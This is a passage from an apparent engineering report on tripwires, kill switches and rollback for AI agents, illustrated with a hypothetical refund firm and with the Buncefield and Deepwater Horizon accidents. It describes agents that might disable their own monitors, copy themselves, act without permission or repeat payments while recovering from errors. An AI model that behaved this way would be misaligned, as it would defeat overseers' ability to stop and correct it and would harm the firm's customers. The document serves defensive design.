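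A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Raising its test lever simulated a full tank. Lowering the lever was useful only on switches used to detect a low level, and in Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal between tests, but the manufacturer had not explained this. The contractor that installed the switch thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever either stayed down or could drop by itself.

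By 05:37 petrol was pouring from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at about 06:01, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, a court ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

Staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but no working signal to prompt them. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and supervisors sometimes freed it without logging the fault. Several staff did not know that the red emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected to the valves.

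The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below level. This is a better safeguard than a padlock and an instruction because it removes the dangerous position. Software can be left in a similarly dangerous state. If the refund firm's tripwire has a test mode that suspends the hold on payments, that mode should end automatically after a few minutes.

### Separating the trip from the process

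One thing the Buncefield design got right was making the switch independent of the gauge. Under IEC 61511, a safety system is normally separate from the system that runs the process. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, gives reducing shared failures as one reason. US reactor rules allow some sharing, but if a shared part fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for the protection system, according to the summary in the NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996).

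Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells chemical plants to treat a failure of the ordinary control system as something that could start an accident, and not to count that system as protection. It also says sensors should measure the danger as directly as possible, for example by measuring the flow of cooling water rather than whether the pump is running. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light misled operators about whether a valve was open because it showed only whether the valve had power.

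At the refund firm, the tripwire should count and hold payments at the payment gateway, where they leave the firm. A tripwire that counts entries in the agents' log and then sends the agents a stop command relies on the agents both to record payments accurately and to obey the command.

### Stopping when the signal is lost

A trip can also lose its power or its connection. US reactor rules require the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, when that happens. Chemical plants commonly do this with a valve that air pressure holds open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve.

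The refund firm can control its gateway with a stop command or a permission. With a stop command, the gateway keeps paying until it receives a message to stop, so a broken network link or an expired password lets faulty payments continue. With a permission, the gateway pays only while it keeps receiving a message that all is well. Engineers call this regular message a heartbeat, and the timer that waits for it a watchdog. The watchdog has to be external because a frozen program cannot report that it has frozen. The guidelines to IEC 61511, in IEC's *Functional safety* (2003), include a timing diagram for an external watchdog.

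Suppose the tripwire sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the gateway holds all payments after 30 seconds without one. If the tripwire fails just as the sudden fault begins, about 100 refunds go out, worth $4,000 in total, and the bank can still recall them.

The heartbeat has to come from the check itself. If one part of the program sends heartbeats and another counts refunds, the heartbeats may continue after the counting has crashed. Each heartbeat should therefore include the latest count and the time of that count. This would not expose a counter that had stuck, like the gauge at Buncefield, and kept reporting the same number, so the gateway could also treat the same count six minutes in a row as a failure. At an average of 20 refunds a minute, that would happen by chance only about once a year.

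Stopping whenever the tripwire goes silent causes some needless stops. If the network drops out for 30 seconds once a month, the firm has 12 needless stops a year, which cost $6,000 at $500 each. Missing the sudden fault costs $120,000, so the arrangement pays for itself if it catches one fault every 20 years that a dead tripwire would have missed. It is the wrong arrangement where stopping is dangerous, as with a hospital ventilator.

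### How often a trip will fail

Engineers measure a trip's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not work when a fault occurs. The simplified formulas below come from *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand. In them, λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the trip, and τ is the time between tests.

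Take a single counter with a λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden failure in about 57 years, and a test once a year (8,760 hours). The chance that it breaks during the year is about λτ, or 1.75 per cent. On average it breaks halfway through the year and stays dead for the other half, so

PFD = λτ / 2 = 8.8×10⁻³

or about 1 in 114. Put another way, the counter is dead for an average of 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. For comparison, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one in 100 at best.

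The firm can add more counters, which engineers call channels, and combine their outputs by voting. If either of two channels can trip the process, the trip fails only when both channels have failed. The chance that both fail in the same year is (λτ)², and on average both are out for the last third of that year, so the PFD is (λτ)²/3. But a false signal from either channel also trips the process. To keep one false signal from tripping the process, the firm can use three channels and require any two to agree. That trip fails when two of the three channels have failed, and there are three possible pairs, so its PFD is three times as high.

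| Voting | What trips the process | Formula | PFD | False trips a year, if each channel gives one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | That channel | λτ/2 | 8.8×10⁻³ | One |
| One out of two | Either channel | (λτ)²/3 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | Two |
| Two out of three | Any two channels | (λτ)² | 3.1×10⁻⁴ | Almost none |
| Two out of two | Both channels | λτ | 1.8×10⁻² | Almost none |

Two-out-of-three voting avoids most false trips and still misses few real faults. It does not prevent false trips with a shared cause, such as a holiday rush that pushes all three counters over the limit.

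Voting among sensors guards against failure in only one part of the trip. The logic and the device that acts must also work, and when the PFDs of all three parts are small, the trip's PFD is roughly their sum. HSE warns that the device that acts is often the least reliable part. If the refund firm has three counters but only one way to hold payments, with a PFD of 8.8×10⁻³, the trip's PFD is at least 9.1×10⁻³. Adding a second way to hold payments would help far more than adding a fourth counter.

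These formulas also leave out repairs, which can add more to the PFD than hidden failures do. The full IEC 61508 versions, which the 61508 Association (2024) sets out, include repair time and the failures that a system detects by itself. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, a pair of channels with half the failure rate used here has a PFD of 2.6×10⁻⁵ from hidden failures. Running the plant for a month with both channels disconnected whenever one needs repair adds 1.5×10⁻³. The refund firm should keep one channel working during a repair, or stop the agents.

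### When safeguards fail together

So far the channels have failed independently. In practice one cause can disable them all, such as a power cut or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. The usual way to allow for such common-cause failures is to assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. These shared failures act like one extra component on which all the channels depend, so they add βλτ/2 to the PFD. For one-out-of-two voting and a β of 10 per cent,

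PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2 = 0.8×10⁻⁴ + 8.8×10⁻⁴ = 9.6×10⁻⁴

Once shared causes are included, they account for more than nine-tenths of the probability of a missed trip. Adding a second channel cuts that probability by a factor of about nine, compared with 86 when shared causes are ignored. With two-out-of-three voting the probability is 1.1×10⁻³, so the choice between the two arrangements hardly affects missed trips.

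The next table shows what would improve the pair.

| Design | PFD |
| --- | --- |
| Two channels, 10 per cent common cause, yearly test | 9.6×10⁻⁴ |
| The same with a third identical channel, any one of which can trip | 8.8×10⁻⁴ |
| Two channels, with the common-cause share cut to 5 per cent | 5.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Two channels, with a test every six months | 4.6×10⁻⁴ |
| One channel, with a test every month | 7.3×10⁻⁴ |

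A third channel adds almost no reliability, and one channel tested monthly is more reliable than two tested yearly. This is useful for software, where tests are easy to run often, provided the test finds every hidden failure and doesn't leave the trip disabled, as the test lever did at Buncefield.

A share of 10 per cent may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend shares of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. With a share of 15 per cent, the pair's PFD is 1.4×10⁻³, which is 2.6 times the figure for a 5 per cent share.

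The PFD also depends on the method of calculation. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) counts the common-cause term twice for two-out-of-three voting, because more combinations of channels can fail together. That raises the PFD from 1.1×10⁻³ to about 2.1×10⁻³. The failure rates are also uncertain, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, notes that they can differ by more than a factor of ten between databases. A designer can trust these formulas to compare two designs, but the PFD itself is a rough estimate.

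### Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010

The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was temporarily closing off a well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out. The explosions and fire killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves for closing the well, sat on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why the well stayed open.

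An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blades if the rig lost contact. It was designed to act when three things had all failed: power and communication from the rig, hydraulic pressure from the rig, and the link between its two control units. The explosions probably cut all three. A few minutes later a crew member also pressed the emergency disconnect button, but there was no sign that it had any effect.

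The deadman was designed with redundancy. Each of the two control units contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to close the blades. But faulty wiring had drained a vital battery in the first unit before the accident. In the second, the valve that set the blades moving had two electric coils, either of which could open it alone. A wiring error made them work against each other, so the valve would stay shut if both had power. The Board concludes that the valve probably opened anyway, because the battery powering one coil was flat too.

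By this account, the trip activated only because one fault cancelled out another, and it still failed to seal the well. The pipe had buckled and was off-centre, so the blades cut only part of it. They also punctured it, which restarted a flow that the crew had stopped minutes earlier with another valve.

Earlier investigations differ on whether the deadman worked that day. The blades may instead have closed two days later, when an underwater vehicle set off a separate mechanism. The Board calls its own version the most likely, and it had test results that most earlier investigators lacked, but it says it cannot rule out all the alternatives.

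Whichever version is right, the redundancy was weaker than it looked. Both control units worked the same pair of blades, so a pipe in the wrong place defeated both. The deadman started when power was lost, but it needed batteries and stored hydraulic pressure to close the blades, whereas a spring-closed valve needs neither. HSE's guidance treats such supplies as part of the trip, so they have to be as reliable as the rest of it.

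The manufacturer's acceptance test would have caught either wiring fault. The rig's weekly tests covered the parts the crew used for everyday drilling, and neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman.

### Two copies of one model

The nuclear industry has already had to decide when two pieces of software count as separate safeguards. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) lists conditions that can make redundant digital systems fail together, including identical designs or requirements, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies, especially where systems share resources. The NRC wrote the guidance for reactors, but all of these conditions can occur when a firm uses one AI model to check another.

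Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of wrong refunds. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate and its errors were fully independent, only 1 per cent would get past both. If the two had half their misses in common, about 5 per cent would. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions could leave the figure close to 10 per cent.

Anthropic's test of its own monitoring, described earlier, suggests how large the shared part can be. All ten runs missed the same 20 of the 40 simulated attacks. If the runs had been independent, with the same average success rate, all ten would have missed no more than about three of the same attacks.

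A monitor can also share much more than a model with the agents it watches.

| What they share | How one fault disables both | What the refund firm can use instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Both misread the refund policy in the same way | A count or a fixed rule that interprets no text |
| Credentials | The agents can switch the monitor off, or one expired key blocks both | An account that the agents cannot use |
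| Data | The agents' log stops recording, and the count drops to zero | The gateway's own record of payments |
| Servers | A surge of refunds slows the monitor too | A separate machine that sends heartbeats to the gateway |
| Software updates | One faulty release breaks both | Releases on different days |

US reactor rules call for safeguards that work on different principles, as far as practical. A limit on refunds per minute and an AI reviewer meet that description, as long as they don't share the items in the table. Deciding whether two safeguards are different enough is still a matter of judgement. The NRC mentions a published method for scoring diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only basis for a decision.

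### Where the formulas stop working

The formulas assume that a channel works after each test and then breaks at a random moment. Some software failures fit that assumption, such as expired passwords, full disks and lost network connections, but a design defect is present from the first day and has an effect only when the right conditions arise. Suppose the refund firm's counter ignores payments in euros. It passes every test in dollars but misses every fault in euros, so its chance of failure is the share of faults that involve euros. Testing it more often in dollars does not reduce that chance, and neither does adding a second copy, which has the same defect.

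The NRC accepts that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such shared defects are, and that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on a controlled process of specification, design, checking and modification. Developers of AI models cannot specify a model's behaviour in the same detail, and a supplier may change the model between one test and the next. In its guidance, HSE treats using any learning system to control a process directly as novel, and asks for a separate risk assessment.

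Another assumption is that the trip fails independently of the fault it guards against. A surge of refunds can overload the database that the counter reads, and an agent looking for a way around a restriction may disable the monitor that enforces it. The tripwire is then most likely to fail when the firm needs it, and an average over the year will hide this. If a supplier quotes a probability of failure for an AI monitor, the firm should ask which faults the supplier tested and whether the agents could reach the monitor during those tests.

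## Choosing what to stop, and how far

A tripwire's action has to end the harm and leave the process in a safe state. Switching everything off usually ends the harm, but it can leave the process in an unsafe state. It can also be so disruptive that staff become reluctant to let the tripwire act.

### Finding the safe state

The designer finds the safe state by asking, for each stage of the work, what would happen over the next minute, hour and day if work stopped there. At the refund firm, the answer depends on which stage a refund has reached.

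| Where the refund is when everything stops | What happens if nobody acts | What makes it safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent is reading the claim | The customer waits | It is already safe |
| The agent has marked the order as refunded but has not sent the payment | The accounts are wrong and the customer cannot claim again | Sending the payment or reversing the entry |
| The payment is in the firm's own queue | The customer waits | It is already safe |
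| The bank has the payment instruction | The payment becomes final within 30 minutes | Recalling it, if it looks wrong |

The second row is a half-finished transaction. A payroll program that stops after paying 400 of 1,000 employees causes similar trouble. Running it again from the start pays those 400 twice, unless the program kept a record of whom it had paid.

A firm can refuse new jobs but let those in progress finish. The number in progress is the rate at which jobs start multiplied by the time each one takes, so a system that starts 200 refunds a minute, each taking 15 seconds, has 50 in progress. Letting them finish adds at most $2,000 in wrong refunds, which the bank can recall. Cutting them off could leave 50 mismatched records, which would take someone about four hours to sort out and cost about $125 in wages. The firm should let the jobs finish if it can rely on the recall, and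 cut them off if payments become final immediately.

Equipment that must keep running needs another controller to take over when its usual one is shut down. Suppose an AI agent runs the compressors in a cold store. If the agent is shut down while the compressors are off, they stay off and the food spoils, so the tripwire should hand control to an ordinary thermostat. Keeping the agent's last command would be simpler, but that command may be what went wrong.

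Customers can depend on a service too. Shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Most people can wait a day for a refund, but a pharmacy whose agent reorders insulin needs staff who can still place the order by phone. The pharmacy can't rely on that fallback if nobody there has ordered by phone for a year.

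The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. It also recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. A designer can follow both recommendations by stopping only the dangerous function. The refund agents could keep answering questions and recording claims while the firm holds every payment.

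### A ladder of responses

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses graduated responses instead of a choice between allowing an agent to run and shutting it down. For office work, there could be five levels of response.

| Step | What happens | When to use it | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | A cap limits actions per minute | The pattern is odd but may be genuine, and each action is small | Prevent one large mistake |
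| Require approval | A person approves each action before it runs | Single actions matter, and there are few enough to read | Keep up with a surge |
| Pause new work | Jobs in progress finish and new ones wait | A fault is likely, but jobs in progress are harmless or reversible | Prevent harm from jobs in progress |
| Isolate | The suspect part loses contact with other systems but keeps running | The fault may spread, or investigators need to observe it | Take back what the part has already sent |
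| Halt | The process ends | Nobody can trust anything the process does, and a safe state exists without it | Make unfinished work safe |

A tripwire should trigger the response that fits the fault, without trying milder ones first. An agent that tries to delete a live database should be blocked immediately, because slowing it down would not prevent the deletion. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rate limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do but cannot prevent a single high-impact action.

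*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes an approval gateway that suspends an agent's request so a person can see who made it and why, its exact details and a preview of its effects. The approval covers only that request and expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. The design lets agents read live systems freely, requires approval for changes and forbids deletions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

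Approval requires enough people to review the requests. The refund firm handles 1,200 refunds an hour and one person can check 12, so approving every refund would take 100 people. The firm can require approval only for a small group, such as the largest refunds. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Once requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

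Isolation usually lasts longer than a pause. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a security design, covering employees and agents, in which a "containment" removes some or all of a user's access. The user can lift some containments by passing a check, but only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

Responding to a tripwire should not make it less sensitive. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that breaks a hard rule. If an action only exceeds a behavioural threshold, the system holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly. A limit of 50 refunds a minute, raised this way, would reach 253 after four interventions, too high to catch the sudden fault it was meant to catch. Asking an agent to reconsider may correct a careless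 choice, but a limit that protects the firm's money should not rise because it has tripped.

Each step needs its own time limit and reliability target. *AGENTSAFE* gives the example of a diagnostic agent in healthcare that tries to open a patient's records without consent. The safeguard might have to halt the attempt within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9 per cent reliability. A pair of counters that are tested yearly and share a tenth of their failures would only just reach 99.9 per cent, and that excludes failures in the part that halts the attempt.

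Firms also have to decide which steps to automate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has outlined a way to rate each defensive action's risk to the business and identify the lowest-risk ones to automate, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. These actions often only advise a person, which is too slow for a tightly coupled process. A firm can instead make a stronger action low-risk in advance. For example, it can safely automate a hold on refunds if the hold delays genuine refunds by 15 minutes and loses none of them.

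### The refund firm at 50, 100 and 200 refunds a minute

| Requests in a minute | Likely explanation | Automatic response | What staff do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | A holiday rush or a modest fault | Pay at most 40 a minute and queue the rest | Check five recent refunds |
| 100 | A fault | Hold all payments and confirmation e-mails, while agents keep recording claims | Check a sample, and order any recall within 25 minutes of the first wrong refund |
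| 200 | A serious fault, perhaps in the agents themselves | Hold all payments and e-mails, halt the agents, and recall every refund sent since the rate rose | Look for the cause |

A holiday rush would often push the count to 50, and a full hold would cost $500 each time. Slowing down is enough if staff can finish their check while the bank can still recall the refunds. Suppose 20 of the 50 requests are genuine and 30 are wrong. Two people checking five of these, at five minutes each, would finish in 15 minutes and have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong refund. By then about 390 wrong refunds, worth $15,600, would have gone out, and the bank could recall them all. Without the cap the number would be 480, so the cap makes little difference here. It mainly limits the damage if the fault gets worse during the check.

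A rush averaging 40 requests a minute would almost never reach 100 in a single minute, so at 100 the firm should hold every request. Halting the agents as well would add little protection, because the hold already keeps the money safe, and customers would lose a service that still works.

At 200 a minute, the agents may be repeating their work or starting copies of themselves. The firm should then halt the agents, because anything else they do, such as changing customers' accounts, is also suspect.

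The graded response also gives the firm a second chance to catch the slow fault, which reaches 50 requests a minute after 15 minutes and 100 after 40. If staff mistake it for a rush and lift the cap, the hold still takes effect at 100. By then, only the excess refunds from the first ten minutes are final, about 100 refunds worth $4,000. A single trip at 200 would let the loss reach $144,000.

### The software circuit breaker

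After a hold, the firm needs a safe way to resume. Software engineers use a three-state circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, which lets current flow when its circuit is closed.

1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures over a recent period. If the count reaches the limit, the breaker opens.
2. **Open.** The breaker refuses or queues every request and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker moves to half-open.
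3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets a fixed number of trial requests through and keeps holding the rest. If all the trials succeed, it resets its count and closes. If any trial fails, it opens again and restarts the timer, often with a longer wait.

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. If the service fails, every call may wait many seconds before timing out. An open breaker rejects calls at once, so the program stays responsive and the failed service has time to recover.

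The refund firm would have to change two parts of this design. A wrong refund produces no error message, so the breaker must count requests instead of failures. A completed payment also doesn't show that a trial refund was correct, so a person has to check each one before the firm pays it.

The number of trials depends on the smallest fault the firm wants to detect. If nine refunds in ten are wrong, five trials are enough, because the chance that all five are good is one in 100,000. If only a fifth are wrong, all five would be good about a third of the time, and the breaker would close while the fault remained. A sample of 20, the size used after a CUSUM trip, would nearly always catch that fault, but checking it takes four people 25 minutes.

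A system with an intermittent fault, like Cloudflare's in November 2025, can pass a short trial that runs while the system is working normally. The refund firm could double the wait after each failed trial, from 15 minutes to 30 and then 60, and require a person to close the breaker after the third failure. The breaker should also save its state somewhere that survives a restart. Otherwise, if it crashes while open, it could restart closed and let payments through again.

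Reid and colleagues suggest a circuit breaker for each agent, or for each group of agents working together, with hard limits on the rate of actions, total resource use and the number of tool calls. They acknowledge that these limits are difficult to choose. They would also keep the trigger conditions secret where agents from several firms share a resource, so that the agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

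### Stopping an AI agent

Ending an agent's process is seldom enough to stop its work. A cloud platform may restart the process automatically, programs it launched may keep running, and other systems may still be carrying out its instructions. The NCSC published interim advice on this in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping the process. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing another step, but a script it has already started can still finish.

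*SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers exploit AI agents, lists four immediate stops: revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and shutting down the isolated environments where agents run. A firm could combine these with the NCSC's advice in the following order.

1. **Block replacements.** Turn off automatic restarts and refuse requests for new agents.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists API keys (passwords for software), access that users have granted, server login keys and sessions that are already open. Changing a password may leave an open session working, so the firm has to close sessions separately.
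3. **Cut the network.** Block traffic at a point the agent does not control, including traffic to the model.
4. **Cancel instructions already passed on.** Freeze payment queues, scheduled e-mails, timed jobs and tasks that the agent gave to others.
5. **Stop the agents it started.**
6. **End the process.** Save its logs and its list of other agents first.

The firm should end the agent's process last, because the process's records may be the only list of what it started, and an agent without credentials or a network can do little harm outside its own machine. If the agent is destroying files on that machine, the firm should end the process first and accept the loss of evidence.

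The second step works only if other systems detect that a credential has been revoked. Reid and colleagues point out that a system that checks permission only at the start of a task will let a long task continue after someone has withdrawn permission. They recommend checking again at every privileged action.

A stop will not reach some instructions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of agents in which the software cancels or contains actions in progress, depending on the kind of effect they have, and reports whom it could not reach further down the chain. It then records how long the stop took to spread, what the agents finished in the meantime and what remains exposed. If the stop takes longer than its declared limit, people take over.

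Taking these steps by hand can be slow. On 28 July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a security test. Agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An hour is twice the refund firm's recall window, so the firm would need to script the steps and have the tripwire start them.

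Existing products do parts of this job. Cloud services offer credentials that expire. According to IT Brew, Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026 to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries.

Telling an agent to stop is a poor substitute for any of this. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KillBench, a test in which web pages carry messages meant to halt agents doing harmful tasks. On average, the most effective type of message halted 47 per cent of the agents that had not already refused on their own, and it cut one model's success at harmless tasks from 79 to 22 per cent.

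### Stopping the agents it started

When a supervisor agent stops, the agents it started may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend three controls. With recursive shutdown, a supervisor that stops also signals its sub-agents to stop, and they signal theirs. Limited lifespans end any agent that the signal misses. Population caps limit how many agents can run at once, and similar caps limit their requests and computing power.

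Each control covers a gap in the others. Recursive shutdown fails if the supervisor crashes before it can send the signal. A lifespan limit eventually stops the agents left running, but it doesn't contain a fault that makes agents copy themselves. Suppose an agent starts one copy every minute, each copy does the same, and each has a lifespan of ten minutes. After ten minutes there are about 1,000 agents, nearly all of them too young to have reached the limit. A cap of 50 agents would stop the growth in the sixth minute.

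It also helps if sub-agents inherit limits. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a sub-agent's permissions, budget and lifetime may not exceed those of the agent that started it, unless it has separate authority. If every copy inherited the first agent's remaining time, they would all stop at minute ten.

Some sub-agents work for more than one supervisor, and the firm may not want to stop those. *VERA* (2026) offers a rule for deciding which agents lose their authority. Draw each agent as a point and each delegation of authority as an arrow. If G is the whole diagram and R is the set of arrows that the firm withdraws, the agents that lose authority are

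S = reach(G) − reach(G − R)

In words, these are the agents that a chain of arrows connected to the original source of authority before the withdrawal but not after. Suppose a supervisor delegates to a fraud-checking agent and a payment agent, and both of those delegate to an e-mail agent. If the firm withdraws the fraud checker's authority, the e-mail agent keeps its own, because the payment agent can still delegate to it. But the firm must cancel any messages that the fraud checker asked the e-mail agent to send.

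The rule depends on a complete diagram. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not in it. An orphaned agent that nobody recorded then loses its access even though the shutdown signal never reached it.

### One process or the whole company

A narrow stop costs less and leaves other work running, but it may leave part of the fault running too. Suppose the refund firm divides its agents equally among five countries, each with its own tripwire, and one country's tripwire acts. A needless hold in the other four costs $400. If they have the same fault and nothing stops it, they lose $96,000. Their own tripwires should catch it nine times in ten, which reduces the expected loss to $9,600. By the cost rule for thresholds, the firm should extend the hold if the chance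 that the others share the fault is above

400 / (400 + 9,600) = 4 per cent

All five groups use the same model and refund policy, so a fault in either would easily pass that test, but a problem with one country's bank connection would not.

When nobody knows the cause in time, which is often, the firm should stop the smallest part of the business that is certain to contain the fault, and narrow the stop as it learns more. At Knight Capital, the smallest part staff could be sure of was the firm's whole connection to the market. Cutting it would have interrupted every customer's trading but cost far less than the $460 million the firm lost.

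A company-wide stop is justified when the fault could be anywhere, for example if an intruder has taken over the system that issues credentials to every agent. Even then, the stop should leave the monitors, logs and repair tools running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers emergencies affecting a whole society, also begins with isolating particular systems and reserves network shutdowns for a more serious class of incident.

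A firm has to prepare in advance if it wants to stop only part of a system. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models, according to the University of Surrey. An executive at the security company DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each group's work its own identity. They can then revoke one group's access without affecting the others.

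## Undoing what has been done

After the firm stops the refund agents, wrong payments remain at the bank, wrong entries in the firm's accounts and wrong e-mails in customers' inboxes. Each needs a different remedy, and most remedies work only if the firm prepared them before the fault.

### Sorting actions by how to undo them

A designer can sort the actions an agent may take into three classes, each with its own rule.

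| Class | What undoing it takes | Rule | Example at the refund firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Record a checkpoint first | Changing an address in the firm's own records |
| Compensable | A further action that offsets it at a known cost | Prepare the compensating action beforehand | Sending a refund, which the bank can recall for 30 minutes |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores or offsets it | Ask for approval first | E-mailing one customer's details to another |

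Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, place an action in the first class only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They add a class for actions that are hard to recover from because only a person or an outside process can correct them, such as a refund that has become final.

The class can also depend on the software. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

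Sorting tools by reversibility takes judgement, and even people who know the scheme well disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and these ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools. Another 67 ratings were stricter than the draft, and six were more lenient. Their software treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible, which is a sensible default for firms too.

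### Checkpoints and logs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a log is an ordered record of every change since. With both, a firm can return to any moment after the checkpoint:

1. Stop new changes, and copy the damaged state in case the repair goes wrong.
2. Load the last checkpoint from before the fault.
3. Replay the log up to the last good change.
4. Pick out the genuine changes that people made after the fault began, and apply those as well.

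Skipping the fourth step destroys good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit text files, made a later legitimate edit to each, and then undid the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but if both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A rollback test should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

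*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an AI agent's memory back to an earlier point, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. If the memory is rolled back but a payment is not, the agent may repeat the payment because it has no record of making it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's memory and working environment together, and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use. This system can restore files on the agent's own machine, but it cannot reverse a bank payment.

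### Repeating a request safely

Suppose the bank pays a refund but its reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $80 instead of $40. Engineers prevent this by making the request idempotent, which means that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once:

1. The firm's software attaches a unique key to each refund.
2. The payment system pays the refund and stores the key with the result.
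3. If another request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the stored result and pays nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery in simulated business services that completed a request and then lost the reply. Two commercial models finished 79 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost reply only 21 per cent of the time by retrying. Attaching keys raised this to 33 per cent, because the service recognised keys in only three of the 12 tasks. When the researchers added that support to all 12, recovery rose to 97 per cent.

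Keys are much less useful when a change stops halfway. The next table covers four multi-step tasks in which the services did not recognise keys. It gives the share of tasks that the models recovered, out of those they could complete when no fault occurred.

| When the fault struck | Retry | Retry with a key | Check what happened, then retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
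| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Checking first rescued one of the four half-finished tasks every time but never rescued the other three. In one of those three, an interrupted operation had left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. An agent that can see a half-finished change also needs a permitted way to repair it.

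The faults in *UndoBench* were artificial. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied natural ones in recordings of agents whose own code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end. After adjustment for the sampling method, the estimated rate is about 25 per cent. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something already done, such as a purchase. The rest deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The rate was lower for models from 2025 and 2026, at 12 cases in 82, but nearly all of those came from one small model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

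Letting the agent choose the key does not work well. In a trial of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a model label each operation, and it tended to give a repeated operation a new label. *ACRFence* (2026) describes the same problem with a bank transfer. After software restores an agent to a point before the transfer, the agent makes up a different reference number and sends the transfer again, and the bank accepts it as new.

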